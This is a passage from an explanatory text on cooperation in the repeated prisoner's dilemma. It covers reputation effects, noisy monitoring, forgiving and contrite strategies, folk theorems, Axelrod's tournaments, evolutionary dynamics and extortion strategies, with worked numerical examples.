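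Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, explain the reasoning with the example of a firm and its customers. Each customer buys a customized or a standard product, and the firm puts in high or low effort. The firm's payoff is listed first in each cell.

| | Customized | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Low effort** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Low effort always earns the firm 1 more than high effort, so in a single sale the firm slacks and the customer buys the standard product. If the firm could bind itself to high effort, customers would choose the customized product and the firm would get 2. If customers have no doubt about the firm's motives, a patient firm might average anything from 1 to 2.

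Now suppose customers think there is a 1% chance that the firm is committed to high effort. A customer buys the standard product only if they think high effort is at most 50% likely. A committed firm is certain to make a high effort, so if the firm makes one after such a purchase, later customers' belief that it is committed at least doubles by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. Six such cases raise that belief from 1% to at least 64%, after which customers buy the customized product.

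A firm that always makes a high effort therefore misses the higher payoff on at most six sales. With δ = 0.99, it averages at least 2 × 0.99⁶, or about 1.88. The firm gets at least this much in every equilibrium, because it could always switch to this plan. With δ = 0.9, the same plan guarantees only about 1.06, so the firm has to be patient for the reputation to be worth much.

Under this theorem, a long-lived player in the prisoner's dilemma gains nothing from a reputation for cooperating, because an opponent who plays only once will defect even if certain of meeting a cooperator. The best commitment against such opponents is to defect, so the theorem guarantees a payoff of only 1.

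Cooperation requires an opponent who also plays in later rounds, and the theorem doesn't cover such opponents. A customer who buys only once makes the best choice for today, but a long-lived partner might reject that choice because of what they expect to happen later. Convincing that partner of one's commitment therefore doesn't determine what they will do. Atakan and Ekmekci (2009) note in *Reputation with Long Run Players and Imperfect Observation* that earlier work had shown that reputation results may fail between two equally patient long-lived players.

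### How noise wears a reputation away

In the models so far, every player sees every move correctly. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) examines what happens to a reputation in the long run when opponents see only a noisy signal of the long-lived player's moves. It assumes that any signal can follow any move, and that if a player keeps making the same move, a long enough run of signals would reveal which move it is.

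Their example has the same payoffs as the game between the firm and its customers. Suppose customers see only reviews, which are good 90% of the time after high effort and 10% of the time after low effort. If customers have no doubt about the firm's type, even a very patient firm can average at most 1.875 in any equilibrium, because customers will sometimes punish it for bad reviews that are only bad luck. With a little doubt, a 1992 extension of Fudenberg and Levine's theorem again guarantees a patient enough firm an average as close to 2 as one likes.

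But that average is calculated from the start of the game, and the advantage doesn't last. Cripps and colleagues proved that if the firm is ordinary, customers' belief that it is committed falls to zero with probability 1. Their theorem covers reputations for any fixed way of playing that wouldn't be an equilibrium in a single round, provided customers have only one best reply to it.

To see why, suppose customers thought that an ordinary firm would always make a high effort. They would then learn nothing about its type from reviews, and wouldn't change their behaviour after a bad one. The firm could slack without losing customers, so it would. An ordinary firm therefore has to slack at least some of the time, and its reviews will contain evidence of this.

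Suppose the firm slacks with one customer in ten, customers expect this of an ordinary firm, and they start out 99% sure the firm is committed. One bad review lowers their belief only to about 98%, which does the firm no harm. But the slacking reduces the share of good reviews from 90% to 82%, and after about 160 customers this difference has typically lowered the belief to 50%.

When observation is perfect, a reputation can last forever, because a single lapse exposes the firm and can trigger immediate punishment. Doubt lasts for a similar reason in Kreps and colleagues' model. Ordinary players imitate tit-for-tat exactly until near the end, so the column player learns nothing about the row player's type for most of the game.

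The two results on the firm are compatible, though one guarantees a patient firm nearly 2 and the other shows that its reputation disappears. Fudenberg and Levine start from a given doubt and ask how patient the firm needs to be. The smaller the doubt, the more patience it needs. Cripps and colleagues take the firm's patience as given and let time pass, and the doubt eventually becomes too small for a firm of that patience to profit from it.

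Cooperation can continue after that point. Play settles into an equilibrium of the game without doubt about types, and if the players are patient, the folk theorem often allows that equilibrium to be cooperative. The players then cooperate because the future matters to them, and their doubt about each other no longer adds to the incentive. A reputation can also last if it is for a strategy that is worth following anyway, as grim trigger is between two patient players who can see each other's moves.

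### How a reputation can last

Cripps and colleagues concluded that a model of lasting reputations needs uncertainty about types to be "continually replenished". One way to replenish it is to let the type change, for example when a firm is sold to a new owner without its customers noticing.

In *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012) analysed a long-lived player who may be replaced at random at any time without the opponents seeing it. They calculated two minimum payoffs for this player, one that holds at the start and one that holds after any course of play that could occur. Both approach the full value of the commitment as the player becomes more patient and replacements become rarer, if the range of possible types is wide enough and the two changes happen at suitable relative speeds. The speeds are suitable, for example, when the players meet very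 often.

Suppose there is a 1% chance in each round that the firm changes hands, and that one new owner in ten is committed to high effort. However bad the firm's record, customers must allow at least a 0.1% chance that a committed owner has just taken over. If customers could see effort, nine surprises would bring that belief back above 50%. A firm can therefore rebuild a ruined reputation. This works only if owners rarely change, because if they changed every few rounds, customers could learn little about the current owner from a good record.

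The reputation effect lasts under noise only if doubt about the other player's type is "irreducible" in the sense that behaviour can shift it but never remove it. A type that can change unseen creates this kind of doubt. If the type is fixed, even noisy observation eventually reveals it, however slowly. The doubt must also respond to evidence, because if nothing the firm did could change customers' minds, it would have no reputation to protect and would slack every time.

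The doubt also has to include a type that makes cooperation worthwhile, and it has to be large enough for the time available.

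## What happens when moves are misread or misplayed?

A single mistake can make two tit-for-tat players lose much of what they gain from cooperating. Suppose A and B cooperate for two rounds, and then A defects by accident.

| Round | A plays | B plays | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | Defect (by mistake) | Cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 |
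| 5 | Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 |

In round 4, B copies A's defection while A copies B's cooperation. They swap roles in every round after that, and each averages 2.5 instead of 3. A misread move starts the same alternation. If A cooperates in round 3 but B sees a defection, B defects in round 4.

A second error can end the retaliation or make it worse. If the player who is due to defect cooperates by mistake, both return to cooperation. If the player who is due to cooperate defects by mistake, both keep defecting until there is another error.

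Tit-for-tat copies the other player's previous move, so a game between two tit-for-tat players contains two separate chains of copies. One runs from A's opening move to B's second move, A's third and so on, and the other starts with B's opening move. Each copy has a small chance of error, so after enough copies a move is as likely to be defection as cooperation. Because the chains are separate, all four outcomes become equally likely, and each player's long-run average is (5+3+1+0)/4 = 2.25. Timmermans (2021), in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, a student paper from Delft University of Technology, likewise found that even slight noise cuts tit-for-tat's rate of cooperation with itself from 100% to 50%.

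The error rate affects only how fast the average payoff falls. If each move has a 1% chance of going wrong, the expected payoff is 2.90 in round 10, 2.58 in round 50 and 2.38 in round 100. At δ = 0.9, errors lower the expected total only from 30 to about 29, because most games end before much damage builds up. At δ = 0.99, they lower it from 300 to about 253, because the long future that makes cooperation worthwhile also gives errors more time to spread.

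The figure of 2.25 applies when players defect by accident as often as they cooperate by accident. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, 2015) gives a more general formula. If accidental defection is ρ times as likely as accidental cooperation, and both are rare, the average is (Pρ² + (S+T)ρ + R)/(1+ρ)². This is 1.29 when ρ = 9 and 2.89 when ρ = 1/9.

Grim trigger does worse still, because one error leads both players to defect forever. If each player errs in 1% of rounds, the first error comes after about 50 rounds on average.

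With noise, tit-for-tat is also no longer the best reply to itself in a long game. Among strategies that remember only the last round, the best reply to tit-for-tat under small errors is to always cooperate, according to *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021). If a player who always tries to cooperate defects by mistake, tit-for-tat retaliates once and then both return to cooperating. With a 1% error rate and the payoffs used here, this player averages about 2.96 against tit-for-tat, well above the 2.25 that tit-for-tat averages against itself. But the best reply to a player who always cooperates is to always defect.

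### Three repairs

Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and forgives some defections at random. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, describe a version that forgives one defection in three. If A defects by mistake, B forgives with probability 1/3 and both cooperate again. If B retaliates, A has the same chance of forgiving B in the next round. On average, two retaliations follow each mistake.

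Too much forgiveness makes defection profitable. As with tit-for-tat, an exploiter only needs to consider always defecting or alternating between defection and cooperation. Suppose the game is very long and the generous player forgives a share q of defections. Always defecting earns 5q + (1−q) = 1 + 4q a round, which is more than the 3 from steady cooperation if q is above 1/2. Alternating earns 5 when the exploiter defects, because each defection follows a cooperative move, and an average of 3q when the exploiter cooperates. The average across all rounds is (5+3q)/2, which is more than 3 if q is above 1/3.

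The largest safe rate of forgiveness is therefore 1/3. For any payoffs, this limit is the smaller of (2R−S−T)/(R−S) and (R−P)/(T−P). Núñez Rodríguez and Neves trace it to Per Molander.

The limit on forgiveness is lower when δ is below 1, because the gain from a defection comes a round before the retaliation. A single defection gains 2 points now and loses 3 points in the next round unless the other player forgives it, which happens with probability q. Forgiveness is safe only if 3δ(1−q) ≥ 2, or q ≤ 1 − 2/(3δ). A player can therefore safely forgive about 26% of defections at δ = 0.9 and none at δ = 2/3, the threshold for strict tit-for-tat.

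Contrite tit-for-tat, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, instead tracks whether each player is in good or bad standing. A player is in good standing after cooperating, or after defecting while in good standing against a player in bad standing. Any other defection puts the player in bad standing. The strategy defects only when its player is in good standing and the other player is not. Suppose A and B both use it, and A defects by mistake. A is now in bad standing, so in the next round A cooperates while B defects. A returns to good standing by cooperating, and B stays in good standing because A was in bad standing when B defected. Both then cooperate.

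Win-stay lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0, so it cooperates only if both players made the same move in the last round. Suppose two Pavlov players are cooperating and A defects by mistake. A earns 5 and keeps defecting, while B earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993) reported Pavlov's unexpected success in evolutionary simulations.

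| Round | Contrite A | Contrite B | Win-stay lose-shift A | Win-stay lose-shift B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Defect | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| Next | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| After that | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |

With these payoffs, win-stay lose-shift only just deters deliberate defection, and only if the next round counts as much as the present one. A player who defects in two successive rounds gets 5 + 1 before the other player cooperates again, which equals the 3 + 3 from two rounds of cooperation. Deterrence requires T + P to be no more than 2R, and here both are 6. With discounting, the condition becomes δ ≥ (T−R)/(R−P), which is 1 here but would be 0.75 if the temptation payoff T were 4.5. At δ = 0.9, the two defections are worth 5.9 and the two rounds of cooperation 5.7, so defection is the better choice.

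Contrite tit-for-tat has a different weakness, because it works only if the players agree about who is in good standing. Suppose B misreads A's cooperation as a defection. B retaliates, believing this is justified, but A sees the defection as unprovoked and retaliates in turn. B sees that as unprovoked too, and the two keep alternating defections as tit-for-tat players do. Win-stay lose-shift players return to cooperation after two rounds, with only B defecting in the first and both defecting in the second.

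The table below compares the strategies in a long game. The first column of figures assumes that each move has a 1% chance of being misplayed but that both players see every move correctly. The second column assumes no errors.

| Strategy | Average against itself | Average against always defect | Recovers from a misread move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 1 | No |
| Generous tit-for-tat (forgives 1/3) | 2.97 | 0.67 | Yes |
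| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.98 | 1 | No |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2.95 | 0.5 | Yes |

Even a little forgiveness helps a great deal. A generous player who forgives only one defection in ten averages 2.91 under the same conditions.

Other rules avoid some of these weaknesses. Boerlijst and colleagues changed how contrite tit-for-tat assigns standing, and the resulting strategy, Prudent Pavlov, withstands both misplayed and misread moves. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) presents a rule that prevents repeated exploitation and corrects errors without random forgiveness or a public record of standing.

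### The price of generosity

Tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournaments, which had no noise. For *When in Doubt* (1991), Bendor, Kramer and Stout held a computer tournament with noise to look for strategies that could cope with it. Tit-for-tat did rather poorly. Generous strategies, meaning those that cooperated more than their partners did, were quite effective. Tit-for-tat can't be generous in this sense except by accident, because after its first move it returns only what it has received.

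How well each repair works depends on the other players. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared all three using tournaments, simulated populations and theory. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise. When they had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat did even better, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. Win-stay lose-shift was not robust. Against a player who always defects, it tries cooperating again every second round, so it averages only half a point a round.

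In more recent tournaments, strategies that computers tuned against a large field of opponents have done well. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) used machine learning to train strategies against more than 170 others. The trained strategies and one designed by people were the top performers in noisy tournaments.

In *Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Bendor (1993) studied whole classes of strategies and found that imperfect monitoring creates a sharp trade-off between being cooperative and being hard to exploit. In generous tit-for-tat, for example, a player who forgives more defections recovers from mistakes sooner, but forgiving more than a third of them makes deliberate defection profitable for the opponent.

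Bendor also found that noise can help certain nice strategies (those that never defect first) and can help cooperation emerge among strategies that aren't nice. For instance, two players who open with defection and then copy each other will defect forever if neither makes a mistake, and each will get 1 point a round. Errors scramble their moves, as they do for two tit-for-tat players, and raise the long-run average to 2.25.

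### Signals that both players see

Studying particular strategies can't show how much cooperation is possible under noise, because another might do better. Economists therefore ask what any pair of strategies could achieve with a given kind of monitoring. Monitoring is public if all players see the same signals, such as a market price, and private if they see different ones, such as each partner's impression of the other's work.

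Public signals let players agree on when to punish. Suppose both players can hear an alarm that has a 10% chance of going off if both cooperate and a 90% chance if one defects. They cooperate until it sounds, and then a coin toss that both can see decides whether they defect forever or carry on as before. They can make the punishment milder or harsher by weighting the coin, which can set the chance of permanent defection anywhere up to 100%.

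A defection gains 2 points and raises the chance of an alarm by 80 percentage points, so each player must lose at least 2/0.8 = 2.5 points per alarm to deter defection. But the alarm also sounds in a tenth of the rounds when nobody defects. Each player therefore loses 0.25 points a round to false alarms and averages 2.75. More patience doesn't raise this average, because each player must still lose 2.5 points per alarm. The firm with noisy reviews could average no more than 1.875 for the same reason.

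Players lose more when the alarm is less accurate. If it sounds 30% of the time after mutual cooperation and 70% of the time after a defection, the penalty for each alarm has to be 5 points, and the average payoff falls to 1.5. At 40% and 60%, the penalty has to be 10 points, so players would lose an average of 4 points a round to false alarms. They would then do better by always defecting, and this kind of plan can't work however patient they are.

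Much of the loss arises because the alarm doesn't reveal who defected, so both players have to be punished. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, showed when players can avoid this loss. Their main condition is that players have moves available for which one player's departure never produces the same signal probabilities as another's. The alarm fails this condition because a defection by either player raises its probability to 90%. Separate signals about each player would meet it.

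When the condition holds, sufficiently patient players can sustain any combination of average payoffs that the folk theorem allows under perfect observation. They can make a player suspected of defecting compensate the other, as contrite tit-for-tat does on a small scale, so that the other gains most of what the suspect loses. Over a long game, many of the false alarms against one player cancel those against the other, and the payoff lost to noise can become as small as one likes.

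### Signals that only one player sees

Private signals make punishment harder to justify. If B expects A to cooperate and then sees a bad signal, B will conclude that the signal was an error and has no reason to punish A. Punishing could also provoke retaliation, because A doesn't know what B saw. But if B never responds to bad signals, A can defect without being punished.

One way out is for each player to make the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting. An indifferent player loses nothing by punishing, and so is willing to act on a private signal. Boerlijst and colleagues found simple strategies, which they called equalizers, that give every opponent the same long-run average. With the payoffs used here, for example, a player can hold every opponent to an average of 3 with these rules:

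- Cooperate after mutual cooperation, and after defecting on a cooperator.
- Cooperate with probability 1/3 after cooperating with a defector.
- Cooperate with probability 2/3 after mutual defection.

Against one equalizer strategy, an opponent who always defects meets cooperation half the time and averages (5+1)/2 = 3. An opponent who always cooperates also averages 3. Two players who both use equalizers are in equilibrium, though neither would lose by changing strategy.

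In *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, Sugaya (2022) proved that the folk theorem holds for two players with private signals in all but exceptional cases, provided each player can receive a wide enough range of signals. The players don't have to talk to each other or see a common coin toss. In *Common learning and cooperation in repeated games*, Sugaya and Yamamoto (2020) proved a folk theorem even for players who don't know the state of the world at first and have to learn it from noisy private signals.

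Under these theorems, suitable strategies exist for patient players, but players may need to know δ precisely to choose them. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) considers only strategies that remain in equilibrium at every δ close enough to 1. If the players' signals are private and their errors are independent given the moves, the only such equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is for both players to defect in every round.

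The exact value of δ can matter, as it does for the equalizer. Its probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 keep the opponent indifferent in an endless game where all rounds count equally, but at δ = 0.9 they have to be about 26% and 63%. With perfect observation, by contrast, grim trigger works at every δ from 1/2 upwards. Private noise is therefore especially damaging when the players are also unsure how long the relationship will last.

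### When signals are too poor for the players' patience

The folk theorems take the quality of the signals as given and ask whether players can be patient enough. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, let both vary and proved a limit on every equilibrium:

gain from deviating ≤ √( δ/(1−δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs ).

The gain is how much a player could raise their average payoff per round by changing their moves in some fixed way, such as always defecting, if the other player's moves stayed the same. Detectability measures how much that change alters the probabilities of the signals. If a signal reports a player's move correctly with probability π, the detectability of defecting instead of cooperating is (2π−1)²/(π(1−π)), which is about 7.1 for a signal that is 90% accurate, 0.04 at 55% and 0.0016 at 51%. The variance of payoffs matters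 because players can deter defection only if their payoffs can change in response to signals.

The limit applies to both public and private signals. It holds even if a neutral mediator collects all the signals and advises each player privately, so better coordination can't overcome it.

Sugaya and Wolitzky illustrate the result with a prisoner's dilemma in which each player's move produces its own independent signal. Applying their inequality to the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 gives these upper limits on the share of rounds in which both players cooperate.

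| Accuracy of signals | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2% | 20% | 72% |
| 55% | 37% | 87% | 98% |
| 60% | 71% | 96% | Over 99% |

These are ceilings, and the players may not be able to reach them. When signals are only slightly more accurate than a coin toss, detectability depends on the square of that advantage. If the advantage is halved, the players need an expected future about four times as long to keep the same ceiling.

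Sugaya and Wolitzky also proved a partial converse for public signals that report on each player independently. If detectability is much larger than 1−δ, and no signal is extremely rare, patient players can reach almost any outcome that is better for both than always defecting. Cooperation therefore depends on how patient players are relative to the rate at which information arrives. If players meet ten times as often but each meeting yields only a tenth as much information, δ from one meeting to the next rises, but cooperation is no easier to sustain.

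Larger groups need more total information to cooperate. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) found that when noise affects each player independently, cooperation is impossible if the signals' information capacity, divided by the number of players, is much smaller than the discount rate.

Noise only slightly reduces the gains from cooperation when a defection changes the signals enough, given how patient the players are, and the players' strategies recover from mistakes. At a 1% error rate, the three repairs keep the loss to 0.05 points a round or less. If a defection barely changes the signals, no strategy can preserve much cooperation, however forgiving it is. Well-informed players can also lose cooperation if they use grim trigger, or if they respond to an unreliable alarm by punishing everyone.

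## Does cooperation win in tournaments and evolving populations?

Conditional cooperators have won well-known computer tournaments, and they often spread in simulated populations. Whether they succeed depends on which other strategies are present, how often players make mistakes and how fast new strategies arrive.

The most famous evidence comes from two tournaments that Axelrod held around 1980. He invited people to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each program played against every other program, against a copy of itself and against a program that moved at random, and the highest average score won. The first tournament drew 14 entries, and each game lasted exactly 200 rounds. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won, even though backward induction from a known last round leads to defection in every round.

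Axelrod published the results and then held a second tournament with 63 programs. This time the entrants didn't know how long the matches would be. The rules gave each round a 0.346% chance of being the last, so about half the matches should have run past 200 rounds. In practice, Axelrod drew five match lengths in advance, averaging 151 rounds, and used them for every pair. Tit-for-tat won again. Axelrod attributed its success to five properties: it never defected first, it retaliated, it forgave, it didn't try to outscore its opponent, and it was simple.

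Tit-for-tat can't outscore its opponent in a match. It defects only after the other player has defected, so it finishes either level or 5 points behind. It won overall because so many of its matches settled into mutual cooperation, which earned it 3 points a round.

### Rerunning the second tournament

The program that ran the second tournament is lost, but the entrants' code survives. Knight, Campbell and colleagues got the code working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times, because some programs choose moves at random and the result can vary between runs (*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, 2025). Tit-for-tat had the highest average score, at 2.88 points a round, and won 63% of the reruns. A program by Otto Borufsen, which had originally come third, won 31%. It plays much like tit-for-tat, but it can break out of a run of retaliation, and it stops cooperating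 with opponents that seem random or hostile. With different random draws, Borufsen's program might have won the original tournament.

Most programs kept roughly their original rank. The main exception among the leaders was Champion, named after its author, which fell from second place to twelfth. Its surviving code doesn't reset its count of the opponent's cooperative moves when a new match begins. Knight and colleagues corrected this fault, but it is unclear whether the fault affected the results Axelrod reported.

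The field suited tit-for-tat because many entrants had seen it win the first tournament and designed programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. Players cooperated in 75% of moves. Knight and colleagues then added strategies from a modern collection. Tit-for-tat won in 85% of cases with one added strategy, 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four. It usually still wins when the original programs make up most of the field.

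Tit-for-tat did much worse in a field of 272 strategies. Eleven of the top 16 were computer-trained strategies, and Borufsen's program, in 16th place, was the best of the original entries. The leaders cooperated with each other but appeared to exploit weaker players. Tit-for-tat also lost its lead in the original field when each move had a 1% chance of going wrong. That test is a little unfair to the entrants, who might have written more forgiving programs if they had expected errors.

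Researchers still use tournaments. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) ran their own, entering strategies inferred from language models.

### When the field evolves

A tournament has a fixed field, but in an evolving population a strategy that spreads may then face opponents against which it does badly.

Suppose everyone in a large population uses either tit-for-tat or always defect and meets partners at random. At δ = 0.9, tit-for-tat earns more when more than about 6% of players use it, the same threshold as in the bet on a stranger's strategy. Below that, always defect earns more. So when nearly everyone uses one of these strategies, a rare newcomer using the other earns less than they do.

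Axelrod pointed out that cooperators can overcome this barrier if they meet each other more often than they would by chance. A small group of tit-for-tat players among defectors earns 30 from each meeting between members and 9 from each meeting with a defector, while the defectors earn about 10 per meeting. The group does better than the defectors if more than 1 in 21 of its meetings, about 5%, are between members.

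Defectors can invade a population of tit-for-tat players if enough of it comes to cooperate unconditionally. When nobody makes mistakes, players who always cooperate earn exactly as much as tit-for-tat players, so selection doesn't remove them and they can become common by chance. At δ = 0.9, a defector earns 50 from each of them and 14 from each tit-for-tat player. Once more than 44% of the population always cooperates, a defector averages more than the 30 that the other players earn. Defectors then spread until the unconditional cooperators are gone. Tit-for-tat can recover if it still makes up more than about 6% of the population.

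Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved in 1987 that, without errors, no pure strategy (one that never randomizes) is evolutionarily stable if the future matters enough. Their argument introduces two new strategies at once. Suppose a few players of tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, enter a tit-for-tat population at δ = 0.9. The two strategies always cooperate with each other, so they earn the same. Suppose a few players of suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies, also enter. Tit-for-tat alternates retaliation with them and earns 23.7, while tit-for-two-tats doesn't retaliate against the opening defection and earns 27. Tit-for-two-tats can therefore displace tit-for-tat as long as mutation keeps supplying a few suspicious players.

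Always defect is open to the same kind of attack. Suspicious tit-for-tat never cooperates with a defector, so it scores the same as always defect in a population of defectors and can drift in. If a few ordinary tit-for-tat players then appear, suspicious players earn 26.3 from each of them, while defectors earn only 14. Once suspicious players are common, tit-for-tat players earn 23.7 from each of them, while suspicious players earn only 10 from each other. Cooperation can therefore replace defection in two steps, even though no single new strategy can outscore always defect among defectors.

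In *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2018), Julián García and Matthijs van Veelen show that with a long enough expected future, some chain of mutants leads out of every equilibrium, including those in which the population mixes several strategies. First a harmless mutant spreads by chance, and then another mutant spreads because it gains from the first one's presence. In their simulations, populations keep moving in and out of cooperation, and the share of time they spend cooperating depends on which mutations are likely.

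LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, studied how selection changes a population's strategy when mutants differ only slightly from everyone else. In their endless game, a player who cooperates gives up one tenth of what the other player gains. A strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible result of the last round. They checked 6,561 evenly spaced strategies. Selection lowered all four probabilities at 3,269 of them and raised all four at 1,424. These counts show only the direction of the next small step, but they show that selection often favors less cooperation even when the benefits are large and the game never ends.

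### What mistakes change

Mistakes can stop the drift that undermines a cooperative population. Boyd showed in 1989 that when every kind of mistake can happen, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if it is the only best reply to itself after every possible course of play. Mistakes create situations that would otherwise never arise, and in those situations two strategies that had looked identical can behave differently and earn different payoffs.

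Contrite tit-for-tat, which accepts punishment after its own mistaken defections, is one of Boyd's stable strategies. With a 1% error rate, contrite players average about 2.98 points a round with each other in a long game, while a newcomer who always tries to cooperate averages 2.96 against them. The newcomer earns less because it doesn't punish mistakes. After a contrite partner defects by mistake, it accepts one round of punishment, in which the newcomer could earn 5 by defecting but earns 3 by cooperating. The difference of 0.02 is enough to keep unconditional cooperators rare in a very large population, though chance can outweigh it in a small one.

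Boyd's result applies equally to always defect, which is stable for the same reason. Each time a defector cooperates by accident, a suspicious tit-for-tat player responds by cooperating and loses a point.

Whether cooperation is evolutionarily stable can also depend on the order of moves. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (Park, 2022) examines strategies that use little of the game's history. When both players move at once, win-stay lose-shift is evolutionarily stable if errors are rare and cooperation is valuable enough. Cooperative equilibria still exist when players take turns, but none is evolutionarily stable.

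Fudenberg and Maskin reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Evolution and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games* (1990). They found that stable strategies must be efficient, which in the prisoner's dilemma means that the players cooperate nearly all the time. Their theorem assumes that mistakes are extremely rare, that strategies are pure and have limited complexity, and that players don't discount the future.

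The last assumption, that players don't discount future payoffs, removes always defect. Suppose a mutant cooperates once as a signal, continues if the other player does the same, and otherwise defects forever. Against a defector, the mutant loses 1 point by signaling, but a single point doesn't change its average over an endless game. Two mutants who meet cooperate forever, so the mutant does as well as a defector against defectors and better against its own kind. With discounting, the lost point counts, and the mutant has to be common enough to make up for the loss. The required share is again about 6% at δ = 0.9, and it falls to zero as δ approaches 1. Always defect survived in Boyd's analysis, which allowed discounting.

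### Unpredictable opponents

In the theorems, newcomers arrive so rarely that the population has time to respond to each one. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical dynamics in the evolution of stochastic strategies*, simulated more frequent arrivals. They placed 1,024 players on a grid, each with eight neighbours, and used the usual payoffs. A player's genes set its chance of cooperating in the first round and after each possible result of the previous round, and every gene started at 50%. In each of 500,000 updates, the players made one move against each neighbour, and then offspring of successful players replaced a few players chosen at random.

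Cooperation evolved when replacement and mutation were both slow. The typical strategy cooperated 99% of the time after mutual cooperation but only 23% of the time after being exploited. It also exploited cooperative opponents, cooperating only 32% of the time after it had defected and they had cooperated. The population switched fairly sharply to defection once mutation passed a critical rate, and faster replacement had the same effect. When Iliopoulos and colleagues changed the mutation rate during a run, the population switched from defection to cooperation and back.

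The researchers concluded that defection is the best response to an environment that changes too fast for players to use what they have learned. Results from other versions of the simulation support this. The more rounds players remembered, from one to three, the higher the mutation rates at which they kept cooperating. Cooperation also survived more mutation when there were fewer possible strategies and opponents were easier to predict. When players could have offspring anywhere on the grid instead of next to themselves, neighbours were less likely to be relatives with similar strategies, and cooperation survived only at lower rates of mutation and replacement.

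Unfamiliar strategies keep appearing, so the uncertainty is irreducible, and beyond a certain amount it produces defection. This counts against the claim that lasting uncertainty favours cooperation. It also fits the work on reputations by Ekmekci and colleagues, in which unseen replacements keep a reputation valuable only if the replacements are infrequent.

The studies reach different answers partly because errors and mutations have different effects. An error makes a player depart from a strategy for one move, which exposes how other players respond and so helps selection act on the differences between strategies. A mutation changes how a player behaves for life. A few mutants test whether a population is stable, but many of them make past experience a poor predictor of how the next opponent will behave. Faster replacement also shortens relationships, which is like lowering δ. The theorems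 of Boyd and of Fudenberg and Maskin identify which strategies a few newcomers can't displace, but they don't establish how often a population under constant mutation will cooperate.

### Extortion

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson surprised game theorists with zero-determinant strategies, which give one player considerable control over both players' scores. In *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*, McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues explain that if one player's average score is plotted against the other's, a zero-determinant strategy confines the result to a straight line, whatever the opponent does. Tit-for-tat is a special case, because in an endless game it forces the two averages to be equal.

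An extortion strategy chooses a line that favours its user. One of Press and Dyson's examples, for the usual payoffs, follows these rules:

- After mutual cooperation, cooperate with probability 11/13.
- After cooperating with a defector, cooperate with probability 1/2.
- After defecting on a cooperator, cooperate with probability 7/26.
- After mutual defection, defect.

The extortioner's gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is then always three times the opponent's gain. If the opponent always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7/11 of rounds and averages 3.73, a gain of 2.73, while the opponent averages 1.91, a gain of 0.91. No other strategy earns the opponent more than 1.91, so an opponent interested only in its own score will end up cooperating fully and accepting the smaller gain.

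Extortion does badly when extortioners meet each other. Each tries to gain three times as much as the other, which is possible for both only if neither gains anything. These are the long-run averages for the row strategy.

| | Against extortion | Against tit-for-tat | Against always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Extortion** | 1 | 1 | 3.73 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Always cooperate** | 1.91 | 3 | 3 |

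An extortioner never scores less than its opponent in the long run, but other strategies can invade a population of extortioners. Extortioners average 1 point per round against each other. A newcomer who always cooperates earns 1.91 against them, so unconditional cooperation spreads. Tit-for-tat spreads too, because its players earn as much as extortioners when the two meet and 3 when they meet each other. An extortioner who enters a tit-for-tat population earns 1 while everyone else earns 3.

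Christian Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found in 2013 that in reasonably large populations, extortion helps cooperation evolve but doesn't last. It survives in very small populations, where outscoring one opponent matters more. It also does well when two populations evolve against each other, such as hosts and the organisms that live on them, if the extortioners are in the population that evolves more slowly. The faster population then adapts to the extortioners, much as the opponent does in Press and Dyson's example.

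Knight and colleagues added a set of zero-determinant strategies to Axelrod's second tournament, and these strategies were scattered through the rankings. The winner was a generous one, meaning that it falls further short of the mutual-cooperation payoff than its opponent does. Tit-for-tat came fourth.

### Not knowing whether a meeting is the last

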